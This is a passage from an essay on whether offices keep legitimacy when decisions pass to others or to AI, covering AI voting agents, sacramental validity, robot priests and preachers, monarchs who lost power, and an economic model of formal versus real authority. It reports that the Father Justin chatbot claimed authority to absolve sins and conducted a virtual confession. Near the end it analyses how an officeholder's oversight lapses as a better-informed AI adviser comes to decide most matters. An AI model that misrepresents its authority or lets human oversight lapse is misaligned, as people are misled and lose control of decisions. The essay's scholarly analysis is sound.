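The models' errors did not fall evenly across groups, so they would not cancel out in a total. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. Suppose that 550 conservatives want a bill to pass and 450 liberals want it to fail, and that an agent votes correctly for 70 per cent of the conservatives and 80 per cent of the liberals. The bill gets 475 votes, 385 from conservatives and 90 cast by mistake for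 liberals, and fails by 50 although most people wanted it to pass.

### Whether a predicted vote is the voter's act

Lavi compares a personal agent to a hired lawyer. People already act through others, and the law treats the result as theirs. A British voter who cannot get to the polling station can appoint a proxy, and the ballot counts even if the proxy ignores her wishes. On this view, a citizen who sets up an agent and lets it vote has voted, just as a tenant who sets up a standing order has paid her rent each month without thinking about it.

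From 1984 until 2016, Australians voting for the Senate could put a single mark beside a party's name, and the party's published list then filled in their ranking of every other candidate. By the end, more than 95 per cent of voters did this. Their votes were valid, though hardly anyone had read the lists. In 2013, small parties arranged their lists so skilfully that a candidate in Victoria won a seat with a party that had received about half of one per cent of first preferences there. Parliament abolished the lists before the next election. Many Australians evidently felt that the ranking was not really theirs, even though they had technically endorsed it.

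The opposite answer is that a prediction is only evidence about what someone would choose. A friend may know for certain that a woman will order the fish, but the woman hasn't ordered until she tells the waiter. The difference is especially clear with the Brazilian models, which predicted people's preferences without data on any choice those people had made. They would assign identical votes to two women of the same age, education, town and politics. Even a more accurate prediction would not be a choice. A citizen may change her mind while reading a bill, or stay home because she dislikes both options, and a system that votes for her based on last year's opinions takes away both possibilities.

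Each answer is right about a different system. If a government ran a perfect model of a woman without her consent, the output would not be her vote, whereas if she appointed a poor agent, its mistakes would be hers to accept or correct. Accuracy therefore matters to whether she should appoint the agent, but appointing it makes the vote hers. The Australian lists suggest that even this has a limit, because an agent that votes on several hundred bills a year, none of which she looks at, has her permission only in the weak sense that a party list did.

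## Ordained and religious office

A Catholic bishop ordains a priest by laying his hands on the man's head and saying a set prayer. From then on the priest can do things no layman can, such as consecrating bread and wine at Mass or absolving someone who confesses a sin. In Catholic teaching, a dishonest priest's absolution is as valid as a saint's, whereas voters can remove a politician who governs badly. Few offices separate authority so completely from how good the holder is, and the reasons go back to a dispute among Christians in Roman North Africa.

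### The Donatists and Augustine

In 303 the emperor Diocletian ordered Christians to hand over their scriptures for burning. Some clergy complied, and other Christians called them *traditores*, people who hand things over. A few years after the persecution, Caecilian became bishop of Carthage. His opponents claimed that Felix of Aptunga, one of the bishops who had consecrated him, was a *traditor*. In their view Felix had no holiness left to pass on, so Caecilian was not a bishop. They elected a rival, whose successor Donatus gave the movement its name. An official inquiry cleared Felix, but the split lasted more than a century, and Donatists rebaptised anyone who joined them from the other side.

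Augustine, who became bishop of Hippo in the 390s, argued that the charge against Felix would not have mattered even if it were true. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Christ is the one who baptises, and the minister only carries out the act.
2. A minister's sins cannot spoil something that isn't his. Water that runs through a stone channel still feeds the garden, although nothing grows in the channel.
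3. So a baptism by a wicked minister is real, and nobody should repeat it.

Augustine also had a practical argument against the Donatist bishop Petilian, who held that the conscience of the person giving baptism cleanses the person receiving it. Augustine asked how anyone could then know that he was baptised, since nobody can see into another person's conscience. The same argument applies to secular offices, since a couple should not have to investigate the registrar's private life to find out whether they are married.

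Augustine accepted the Donatists' baptisms as valid, but thought people gained no benefit from them until they joined the Catholic Church.

### What makes a sacrament valid

Catholic theologians later expressed Augustine's view by saying that a sacrament works *ex opere operato*, from the work done, not from the merit of whoever performs it. The Council of Trent made this official doctrine in 1547. *Gestis Verbisque* (2024), a note from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, restates the rule and lists three requirements for validity. Canon law, the Church's legal code, determines who can act as minister.

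- Matter is the physical action, often with some material such as water, bread or oil.
- Form is the set of words that give the action its meaning.
- Intention means that the minister must intend to do at least what the Church does.
- The minister must be someone able to perform that sacrament. Only a priest can say Mass or absolve, and only a bishop can ordain, but in an emergency anyone can baptise, even an atheist.

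A valid sacrament does not require the minister to have faith or good morals. A priest who no longer believes in God can say a valid Mass as long as he means to do what the Church does.

A sacrament can be valid even when performing it is unlawful. A priest suspended by his bishop breaks Church law by saying Mass, but the Mass is valid. The rule for absolution is stricter. A priest normally needs the Church's permission to hear confessions as well as ordination, and without that permission his absolution usually has no effect. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith holds that any change to a sacrament's words is gravely unlawful, even if the sacrament remains valid.

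Intention raises Augustine's difficulty again, because nobody can see it. The Dicastery answers that ministers ordinarily show their intention by using the prescribed words and actions. But this isn't always enough. The Vatican treats Mormon baptisms as invalid, even though they use the same formula as Catholic ones, because Mormons mean something essentially different by Father, Son and Holy Spirit.

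### One wrong word in Detroit

Between 1986 and 1999 Mark Springer, a deacon at a parish near Detroit, performed nearly 800 baptisms, according to CBS News. He would say "We baptize you" instead of the rite's "I baptize you". Catholic News Agency reported that the archdiocese learned of this in 1999 and told him to stop. The archdiocese considered the baptisms unlawful but valid.

In *Responses to Questions Proposed on the validity of Baptism* (2020), the same Vatican office, then called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, ruled that baptisms performed with the words "We baptise you" instead of "I baptise you" were invalid. Ministers had apparently adopted "we" to include the family and the congregation, and to avoid suggesting that the priest alone held a sacred power. The Congregation objected that it is Christ, not the people present, who baptises. He acts through the minister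 who says "I", so the minister cannot speak for the parents or the parish. It quoted Augustine's remark that even when Judas baptises, it is Christ who baptises. By this principle, a baptism is valid even if a traitor performs it, but invalid if a well-meaning deacon says "we".

Matthew Hood, a priest in the archdiocese, read the ruling and knew that his baptism was on video. The 1990 recording showed Springer saying "we". As Detroit Catholic's *Local priest’s invalid baptism had ripple effect on sacraments, archdiocese says* explained, only a baptised person can receive confirmation or holy orders, so Hood's confirmation and ordination were also invalid.

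| Act | Did it take effect? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hood's baptism, 1990 | No | Wrong form |
| His confirmation and first Communion | No | He was not baptised |
| His ordination as a priest, 2017 | No | He was not baptised |
| Masses he said, absolutions and anointings he gave | No | He was not a priest |
| Baptisms he performed with the right words | Yes | Anyone can baptise |
| Marriages he conducted | In doubt | The couple marry each other, but the Church requires an authorised witness |

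Within ten days, Hood received baptism, confirmation, Communion and ordination as a deacon and then as a priest, according to Catholic News Service's *Changing words in sacraments can make them invalid, dicastery warns* (2024). The Archdiocese of Detroit also had to look for the people he had served, some of whom, the Associated Press (2020) reported, now had reason to question their marriages and confessions. DW's *Thousands may need baptism renewal after US priest errs* reported that a priest in Phoenix named Arango resigned after admitting that he had regularly used an incorrect formula.

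Hood's ability as a priest did not change between July and August 2020. His case resembles that of Georgia's unsworn jury, but courts are often more lenient about officials. Under the American de facto officer doctrine, a court can uphold the acts of someone who held an office in good faith, even if his appointment turns out to have been flawed. Catholic law can supply a missing permission in some circumstances, but not a missing ordination.

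The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Augustine's practical aim of sparing people from depending on a fault they could not see. Hood's parishioners did not have to worry about his conscience, but their sacraments still depended on a baptism recorded in a thirty-year-old family video that none of them had watched. Archbishop Allen Vigneron replied, in a statement from the Archdiocese of Detroit, that God has bound himself to the sacraments but "is not bound by the sacraments", so those who came in good faith still received some measure of grace. On this view, a valid sacrament makes grace certain, but people can receive some grace without one. The harm is then much milder than the ruling alone would suggest, and it remains unclear how much anyone would lose by receiving sacraments from an ineligible minister.

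### Whether software could be a priest

A machine could easily get the matter and form right, since a robot arm can pour water and a loudspeaker can recite the prescribed words without slipping into "we". The other two requirements exclude it. Canon law reserves ordination to baptised men, and the Dicastery holds that right intention makes a sacrament "a truly human act, removed from any automatism". The Dicastery was writing about careless clergy, but its wording would be hard to reconcile with a robot minister.

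In Catholic teaching, ordination permits a man to perform rites and also changes what he is, so that he can act in the person of Christ. In *An Embodied vs a Silicon-based Priesthood*, Pulis (2021) asks how an unconscious thing could undergo such a change. He adds that a priest shares the human nature that Christ took on, and that only a rational soul can be conformed to Christ.

Baptism is a harder case, because the person who performs it does not need to be ordained. An atheist nurse can baptise a dying baby because she can mean to do what Christians do, even if she thinks it achieves nothing. In an emergency, canon law allows any human being (*homo*) with the right intention to baptise. If a machine could mean something by its words, the only remaining obstacle would be that it isn't human. Pulis's point about shared human nature could perhaps justify excluding the machine, but he makes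 that point about priests.

In a Vox interview quoted by Angelus News, Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, doubted whether ordination really changes a priest's being and said that AI challenges Catholicism "to move toward a post-human priesthood". She pointed to the Church's sexual abuse crisis and its male hierarchy, and noted that a robot could be gender-neutral. She had in mind "partnership, not replacement" for human priests, according to PinkNews' *Catholic theologian wants gender-neutral robot priests to tackle church's 'sexual abuse crisis'* (2019).

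Her point about abuse concerns the quality of priests, and on Augustine's view a better minister does not make a sacrament more valid. Her point could still be a strong reason to keep certain men away from parishioners. Her doubt about ordination is more fundamental. If ordination only assigns someone a job, a church could in principle assign that job to a machine, which is roughly why the joke about Protestants works. Martin Luther taught that all baptised Christians are priests and that the clergy differ from the rest only in their duties. In 2017 a Protestant church in Germany exhibited BlessU-2, a robot that recites blessings. Sojourners reported that the robot's makers wanted people to ask whether God can bless through a robot, not to replace pastors.

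In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released a chatbot with a video avatar called Father Justin. Gina Christian of OSV News reported that the chatbot had claimed authority to forgive sins. According to the Church Times, a journalist from The Pillar, a Catholic news site, went through a virtual confession with it that ended with absolution and a penance. Catholic Answers then dropped the title "Father" and explained that it had not laicised the character "because he never was a real priest". Even a human priest could not have given absolution over the internet. *The Church and Internet* (2002), from the Vatican's communications council, ruled out online sacraments.

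### Sermons, counsel and teaching

Validity doesn't apply to most of a priest's weekly work, which includes preaching, teaching, visiting the sick and advising people about their marriages. Canon law reserves the homily at Mass to clergy, but the Mass is still valid if the homily is poor or a machine wrote it. Catholics already use software for some of this work. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* describes Magisterium AI, which answers questions about Church teaching. The overview *What about spiritual needs?* covers several devices, including SanTO, a saint-like robot that helps people to pray.

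Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asked priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without exercise, and that giving a homily means sharing one's faith, which AI "will never be able" to do. He added that people want to see the priest's own experience of knowing and loving Christ.

Better software would strengthen the first reason, since a priest who relies on it would practise less. The second reason depends on seeing a sermon as testimony. A lawyer may be more eloquent than a witness, but he can't testify in her place because he did not see what happened. This standing to testify differs from ordinary competence, and also from procedural legitimacy, since ordination alone does not give a priest anything to testify to.

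There is, however, old precedent for preaching a sermon someone else wrote. Augustine, in *On Christian Doctrine*, allowed a preacher who spoke well but had no gift for composition to memorise another person's sermon, provided he did not deceive anyone. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of homilies for clergy to read aloud, because many could not be trusted to write their own. A priest who reads a machine's sermon and believes all of it seems to be in a similar position, unless it matters that the people who wrote the earlier sermons believed them too.

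### Robot preachers and donations

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, tested whether congregations mind robot preachers. Their starting theory was that people learn religious beliefs mainly from those who make sacrifices or take risks for them, just as someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is much more convincing if he eats it. By this theory, a robot should be less convincing than a celibate monk because it has nothing to give up for its faith.

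The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives a 25-minute sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, paid each of them 1,000 yen, and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who heard Mindar, 68 per cent donated, compared with 80 per cent of those who heard the human. Visitors rated the human preacher's credibility at 3.51 out of 5 and Mindar's at 3.12. But people had chosen which hall to enter, the two sermons were different, and Mindar's audience was less likely to believe in God (39 per cent did, compared with 62 per cent of the human preacher's audience). The gap in donations remained when the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many people gave the whole sum.

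The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with most of these problems. A robot and a human delivered the same sermon on randomly chosen days, and 239 visitors took part. Those who heard the robot gave about a quarter less, by the researchers' statistical model. They were also less willing to hand out flyers and found the temple less credible. However, Jackson and colleagues assigned days rather than individual visitors, over only two weeks, but analysed the visitors individually, so one unusually busy or generous day could have affected the result more than the figures suggest.

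Medical Xpress (2023) reported on a third study, in which 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Those who believed an AI had written it found it less credible and thought an AI program was less able to think or feel. This is closer to the situation Leo has in mind, although there a priest would deliver the text and might not say where it came from.

In Kyoto the robot reduced giving mainly among people who thought highly of human preachers. It had no clear effect among those who did not. This fits Delio's suggestion better than one might expect, because a church whose clergy had lost people's trust might lose less by using machines.

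The robots in these studies recited fixed texts, and people may respond differently to systems that can hold a conversation. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in a confessional booth, making clear that the AI did not hear confessions. About two thirds of the visitors who left feedback described the conversation as a spiritual experience. They had chosen to try it, so this is weaker evidence than the Singapore experiment. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) reports five studies that link robots and AI at work, and even reading about advances in AI, with weaker religious belief. Most of the evidence is correlational, but if the link is causal, churches may lose members to automation whether or not they use it.

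### Popes on decisions outside the Church

Popes have also objected to letting machines make secular decisions. Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He was also uneasy about software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, because people can change in ways their records do not predict. Leo devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. That October, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that giving AI legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

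Requiring oversight is much less strict than the rule for sacraments. A judge could meet an oversight requirement by supervising a machine that passes sentence, but a priest who supervised a machine while it pronounced absolution would not have absolved anyone.

### The oven of Akhnai

A famous story in the Babylonian Talmud tells of rabbis who refused to defer to a better-informed decider. In about the year 100, they argued over whether an oven made of separate rings with sand between them could become ritually unclean. Rabbi Eliezer said it could not. When his arguments failed to persuade the others, he called for miracles. A carob tree moved a hundred cubits and a stream flowed backwards, but the others replied that trees and streams prove nothing about law. Finally a voice from heaven declared that Eliezer was right. Rabbi Joshua stood up and answered by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not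 in heaven."

Another rabbi, Jeremiah, later explained the answer by saying that the rabbis ignore heavenly voices because God had already given the law at Sinai, including an instruction to follow the majority. The instruction comes from a verse in Exodus that warns against following a majority into wrongdoing. In the story, God laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

The lawgiver is at least as strong a candidate in the replacement test as any machine could be, yet Joshua says that the voice has no place in the decision, without claiming that it is mistaken. The rabbis had been willing to hear Eliezer's arguments, so a machine with a good argument could presumably have changed their minds, but it would not have had a vote.

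The Talmud is less consistent about this than people who quote the story often suggest. In another passage, a heavenly voice rules that the law follows the school of Hillel over the school of Shammai, and the rabbis generally accept this. In the story of the oven, the majority went on to burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and excommunicate him. Crops then failed, and a storm nearly drowned the head of the rabbinic court. The storytellers evidently thought the majority had the right to decide but had treated Eliezer cruelly.

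### Rulings that rest on learning

In Sunni Islam, a fatwa is an answer by a scholar, called a mufti, to a question about religious law. Unlike a judge's ruling, it is not normally binding, and the person who asked can consult another mufti. A mufti's authority comes mainly from his learning, although tradition also expects him to be pious and to understand the questioner's circumstances. He is therefore more like a surgeon than a priest, whose authority comes from ordination.

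Dubai's religious affairs department introduced an automated fatwa service in 2019, at first limited to about 200 questions about prayer. Current language models can discuss far more of the legal literature. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, has argued that AI can help muftis but cannot replace them, and a mufti may well notice that a question about divorce comes from a frightened woman. But a Muslim who finds a machine's answers more learned and patient than the local mufti's can stop asking him, whereas a Catholic who wants absolution has to find a priest, however good the software is.

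## Hereditary office

The heir to a throne needs no ceremony to become monarch, unlike a priest, who cannot absolve anyone until a bishop has ordained him. Charles III became king the moment his mother died on 8 September 2022, nearly eight months before his coronation.

A fixed order of succession settles in advance who will succeed each holder, so the office is never empty and nobody has to compare candidates. Birth gives someone a claim only under a law that specifies which births count. In 1701, for example, Parliament settled the English crown on Sophia of Hanover and her Protestant descendants, passing over Catholics who had a better claim by descent. In "The Monarchy", a chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot remarked that most of Queen Victoria's subjects had no idea she ruled by Act of Parliament and would have said she ruled by God's grace.

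### The defence of inheritance and Paine's objection

The classic defence of hereditary office is that it prevents wars of succession. If the crown went to the ablest person, any general with an army could claim to be the ablest, but it is hard to dispute who is a king's eldest son. The Roman Empire had no firm rule of succession, and in the year 69 four men held the throne in turn. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell compared 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800, and found that monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. In a milder version of the argument, Bagehot thought that opening the highest position in the country to competition would make politicians even more ambitious and envious.

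Thomas Paine attacked hereditary monarchy in *Common Sense* (1776). He argued that because people are born equal, nobody has a right to set his own family above all others for ever, and that a generation that accepts a king has no right to impose the king's descendants on its own descendants. He also took it as a sign that hereditary succession is unnatural that it so often gives mankind "an ass for a lion". Against the claim that it prevents civil wars, he counted eight civil wars and nineteen rebellions in England since the Norman Conquest. In *Rights of Man* he added that a hereditary legislator is as absurd as a hereditary mathematician.

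Paine's count of wars is weaker evidence against hereditary rule than it looks, because several of the worst, including the Wars of the Roses, were between relatives who disagreed about the order of succession. Those wars show that the order has to be clear. His objection about equality is much harder to answer. His objection about ability matters only while the monarch makes the decisions, and many hereditary rulers have kept their titles while someone else governed.

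### The Merovingian kings and their mayors

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, for over 250 years until it lost the crown in 751. A king had to belong to the family, but brothers had no fixed order of succession, and they often divided the kingdom and then fought over it. From the mid-seventh century, several kings came to the throne as children, and the mayor of the palace, the most senior official, increasingly governed for them. After 687, one family dominated that office and passed it from father to son.

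According to Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne*, the last Merovingian kings had formal authority but little to do, because the mayor of the palace held the real authority. The king sat on his throne with his long hair and beard, received ambassadors, and gave them answers that the mayor had suggested or even dictated. He lived on an allowance and the income of one small estate, and travelled in an ox cart driven by a ploughman.

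The mayors were slow to take the title as well. In the 650s one of them, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne and was killed for it. Charles Martel left the throne empty from 737 until he died in 741 but never called himself king. In 743 his sons Pippin and Carloman, facing revolts, found a Merovingian named Childeric III and crowned him, probably because people would more readily obey mayors who acted in a king's name.

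The *Annales Regni Francorum*, the royal annals of the Franks, contain the usual account of what happened next. Pippin's envoys asked Pope Zachary whether it was good for the Franks to have kings without royal power. Zachary replied that it was better to give the name of king to the man who had the power, so that order would not be disturbed. The Franks then elected Pippin, and Archbishop Boniface anointed him. Childeric, who the annalist says was falsely called king, had to give up his long hair, the mark of his dynasty, and enter a monastery.

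Historians now doubt much of this story. Charters show that Pippin was still mayor in June 751 and was king by March 752. Costambeys, Innes and MacLean (2014), in *The creation of Carolingian kingship to 800*, explain that the Frankish narratives probably all date from after his death in 768, when his sons needed his accession to look proper. No surviving papal letter or biography from the time mentions Zachary's approval. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, questions whether the pope had any part in the events of 751, and thinks historians have been wrong to treat Einhard as a reliable witness. Einhard wrote about seventy years later and credits the deposition to Pope Stephen, who took office only in 752.

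Pippin's supporters may therefore have made up Zachary's reply afterwards. Even so, it shows that they wanted to justify the change by arguing that the title should follow the power. Pippin was also elected by Frankish custom and anointed, and in 754 Pope Stephen anointed him again together with his two sons. He had good reason to seek this further support, since anyone who became stronger than his family could have used the same argument against them.

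### Japan's emperors and the shoguns

Japanese emperors lost control in stages. From the ninth century, regents from the Fujiwara family governed for emperors who were often their own grandsons. Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war in 1185 and set up a military government at Kamakura, far from the court in Kyoto. The court appointed him shogun, or supreme general, in 1192. His successors soon lost control too, and by the 1220s a regent governed in the name of a shogun, who held office in the name of an emperor.

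The military government gradually took over war, justice, land and eventually foreign relations. Emperors still performed religious ceremonies, awarded court ranks and formally appointed the shogun. The Tokugawa family, which held the shogunate from 1603, told emperors in its 1615 rules to devote themselves to learning. A few emperors fought back. Go-Toba, who had already retired, raised an army in 1221 and died in exile. Go-Daigo helped bring down the Kamakura government in 1333, but within three years one of his generals drove him from the capital.

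No shogun ever made himself emperor. The emperor appointed each shogun, and the imperial family claimed descent from the sun goddess, which no general could match. Keeping the emperor was convenient for the shoguns as long as they controlled access to him, but it meant that someone in Kyoto always had a stronger claim to rule than they did.

In 1858 the shogunate asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States. He refused, but the shogunate signed it anyway, which let its enemies accuse it of disobeying the sovereign. In November 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, handed his authority back to the throne, probably hoping to lead whatever government came next. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma and allied domains seized the palace and proclaimed that the emperor had resumed direct rule. When fighting broke out later that month, they carried an imperial banner,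 and some of the shogun's allies changed sides to avoid becoming rebels.

The shogun's opponents thus used the emperor's title to take power from the shogun. It is less clear that the emperor regained that power, because Emperor Meiji was fifteen years old and a small group of men, mostly from Satsuma and Chōshū, governed in his name. Japan's present constitution, in force since 1947, makes the emperor a symbol of the state with no powers of government.

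### The British Crown and royal assent

British ministers took over the monarch's powers, but the monarch kept the title. A bill still needs royal assent to become law. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse it, on 11 March 1708, when she blocked a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. Both Houses had passed the bill, but a French fleet was then carrying the Catholic claimant to her throne to Scotland. Her ministers, fearing that the militia would join him, advised her to refuse, so even then she was hardly overruling her government.

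The power to choose ministers lasted longer. Bagehot thought Lord North had carried on the American war against his own judgement because George III wanted it. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government, but the new prime minister he chose failed to win a majority at the next election, and the old one was back within five months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since.

Royal assent is now routine. On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords heard in a single announcement that the king had assented to five Acts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Royal Assent* (2026). The Acts included the year's Finance Act and one to lift a limit on welfare payments for families with more than two children.

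A monarch who refused to approve a law might well lose the power to refuse. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium told his government that he could not in good conscience sign a law allowing abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and signed it themselves, and parliament restored him to the throne within two days. When Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg refused to approve a euthanasia law in 2008, parliament changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

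The legal power could still matter in an unusual crisis. The legal scholar Barber (2024), in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, notes that lawyers disagree about what the king should do if a prime minister advised him to veto a bill that Parliament had passed. Some think he must follow the advice and others think he must side with Parliament, so he would have to choose. Monarchs also have some influence in private. Ministers ask for the monarch's consent before Parliament passes a bill that affects the Crown's interests. The Guardian reported in 2021 that Elizabeth II's lawyer had used this procedure in 1973 to press for a change that would hide her private shareholdings. Buckingham Palace replied that the monarch's role in the procedure is purely formal.

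### Bagehot on the dignified and the efficient

In another chapter, *The Cabinet*, Bagehot divided the constitution into dignified parts, which win people's reverence, and efficient parts, which do the governing. He thought every lasting constitution must first gain authority and then use it. The queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient part. People who looked only at the dignified part could easily believe nothing had changed for centuries.

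Bagehot held that the monarch kept only the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. A sensible king would want no others, because after a long reign he could remind a minister what had happened when an earlier government tried the same policy. But Bagehot expected most monarchs to have ordinary ability at best, since princes grow up surrounded by temptation and with little reason to work. He thought an ordinary monarch would usually be wisest to do nothing.

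Bagehot also called the monarchy a disguise, which allowed the country's real rulers to change without "heedless people" noticing. He thought most English people were unfit for elected government and suspected that they would be alarmed to learn how close they were to having it. The British public has now known for generations that prime ministers govern, and it obeys them anyway, which is evidence against his view. The disguise would also have done serious harm, because people who are mistaken about who rules them will blame the wrong person.

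Some of the monarch's work was review in name only. Victoria signed army commissions that any clerk could have signed, and she fell thousands behind, so some officers received their first commission years after leaving the army. George III used to read one class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him it was nonsense to read them because he could not understand them.

### The three histories compared

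| Who kept the title | What others took over | Who gained | How long title and power were apart | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merovingian kings | Government and war | Mayors of the palace | 64 years, from 687 to 751 | The mayor took the title too |
| Japanese emperors | War, justice, land and foreign relations | Shoguns, and sometimes their regents | 676 years, from 1192 to 1868 | The shogun's rivals used the title against him, then governed themselves |
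| British monarchs | Policy, the choice of ministers and the decision on which bills become law | Ministers who depend on Parliament | About 190 years, from 1835 | It has not ended |

The starting dates are debatable because the monarch lost power gradually in each case. But the title did not bring lasting power back to its holder in any of the three. It was more useful to people who wanted to govern in the monarch's name.

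### What a monarch without power is for

Barber considers five ways a leader can benefit a state and asks which are open to a hereditary monarch. The most obvious is skill, but birth is a poor way to select for it. He notes that defenders of monarchy often contradict themselves by claiming both that the monarch has no political influence and that the country is lucky to have her advice. A monarch might also settle a deadlock simply by choosing. But in most real crises people want a good choice, and a monarch who could not make one would be no more useful than a coin toss.

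Some leaders are valuable because of how they came to office. Electing a president, for example, treats citizens as equals. Inheritance had a similar value while people believed that God chose the heir. Barber thinks that without this belief, inheritance counts against monarchy because it reserves a great office for one family. A lottery also ignores merit, but it gives everyone the same chance. Barber also considers whether a monarch could serve as a scapegoat for the state's failures, but finds this too cruel to justify keeping the office.

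He thinks the best argument is that a monarch can be an exemplar, someone in whom very different people see what they value about belonging to their country. This takes skill. If a king gives a speech about protecting nature, an environmentalist may hear a call to act on climate change, and a traditionalist a defence of village churches and hunting. A prime minister cannot do this for long because she has to vote.

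Sooner or later an heir will be bad at the job. A failing president still has the authority of the election, and voters can replace him in a few years, but Barber thinks a failing monarch has nothing left to justify her position. He therefore calls monarchy a time-limited form of government, although it can last a long time. If he is right, birth can give someone a valid legal title while doing almost nothing to show that people ought to accept it.

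Under the replacement test, software could assent to bills as well as the king does, since he has nothing to decide. It is less clear whether it could be an exemplar. Barber mentions that even invented or half-invented characters have been exemplars, but he also thinks monarchy works partly because people see a family on the throne and imagine they belong to it.

### The end of inherited seats in the House of Lords

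Until 1999, hundreds of people could vote on British laws because they had inherited a peerage. Peers without legal training had stopped judging appeals in 1844, but they still made laws. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed more than 600 hereditary peers and let 92 stay as an interim measure, which lasted 26 years. When one of the 92 died or retired, a by-election usually filled the place, and only hereditary peers could stand. In 2016 Viscount Thurso won a by-election that had seven candidates and three voters.

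The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March and removed the remaining hereditary members on 29 April. In a press release, *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords* (2026), the government argued that nobody should vote on legislation solely because of an inheritance, and that places in Parliament should not be reserved for people born into certain families. The minister Nick Thomas-Symonds added that Parliament should be a place where "merit counts".

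Many of the hereditary members returned as life peers. The House of Lords Library (2026) lists 85 hereditary members when the bill passed, all men, aged 39 to 95. The opposition said it relied on their experience, and the government agreed to create extra life peerages. Of the 85, 29 received one. Earl Howe, who had sat for more than 41 years, became Lord Curzon of Amersham, although the House still calls him Earl Howe because that title is senior. He has the same knowledge and the same vote as before, but now sits by appointment. The Act made the Lords less hereditary, but voters still do not choose its members.

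The Act begins "Be it enacted by the King's most Excellent Majesty", and the king inherited his part in making laws. Parliament has abolished inherited votes, which could change a law, but has kept the king's assent, which is in practice a formality.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An official who approves whatever an AI system prepares is in some ways like Childeric repeating the mayor's answers. But the mayors, shoguns and ministers wanted the title or the powers that went with it. They had relatives to promote and rivals to fear, and other people could see them competing for power. An AI system may have no such ambitions. The people who build or control it could then gain power, or nobody may gain it, and officials may stop deciding simply because the system's answers are better. Without someone like Pippin seeking the title, people might never have to ask who ought to hold it.

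The public could also, in time, hold British ministers to account. When William IV dismissed his government in 1834, only a small minority of adults could vote. By 1928 all men and women over 21 could, and they could remove a prime minister, though not a king. Voters had eventually gained control over power that the monarch had lost. They do not automatically gain similar control when officials hand decisions to a machine. Voters can dismiss the officials, but the new ones may depend on the same system.

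The Japanese case suggests that using a title to recover power also takes soldiers and administrators. The emperor's name was enough to discredit the shogun, but Satsuma and Chōshū had the people ready to take over the shogun's work.

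## How an office keeps its title and loses the decision

An official can stop deciding simply because someone she trusts keeps bringing her good proposals. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of how this happens. It remarks that top executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them, and that a country's president really controls only a few of his government's decisions.

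### A model of trust

An office-holder chooses among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. The best one is worth B to her. At least one is so bad that she would rather do nothing than choose blindly. The more effort she makes, the higher the probability E that she learns which project is best, but the effort lowers her payoff by g(E).

An adviser studies the projects too, and learns about them with probability e. His favourite project is also her favourite with probability α. Otherwise, in the simplest version, his favourite neither benefits nor harms her.

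If she knows the answer, she picks her own favourite. If only the adviser knows, she approves his proposal, because it may well be the best project and at worst it costs her nothing. If neither of them knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term is what she gets by deciding for herself, and the second is what she gets by approving the adviser's proposals. She increases her effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

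g′(E) = (1 − αe)B.

The better informed an adviser is and the more closely he shares the officeholder's aims, the less she gains by finding out for herself. She can overrule him every time, but he effectively decides when he is informed and she is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he is.

Suppose that B is 1 and g(E) is E²/2. Then g′(E) is simply E, and she chooses E = 1 − αe.

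| Adviser | α | e | E | Adviser really decides | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Shares her aims more | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 24% | 0.61 |
| Knows more | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 72% | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 0.91 |

With the fairly good adviser, she works out the answer herself 60 per cent of the time. With the best one, she does so about 10 per cent of the time, and he decides 86 per cent of the time. Nobody has changed the rules, and he has not asked for more power. She has come to trust him and has no reason to complain, because her payoff has risen by more than half.

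Decisions shift from an official to her adviser mostly because of what the adviser knows. To end up making most of her decisions, an AI system would therefore only need to have much more information than she could gather with reasonable effort. Its aims would not have to match hers especially closely.

The model assumes that she knows α. If she believes it is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, she still works out only one answer in ten, and half of the adviser's proposals are useless to her. Her payoff falls to about 0.52, lower than with the fairly good adviser, and she can discover the problem only from the few cases she studies.

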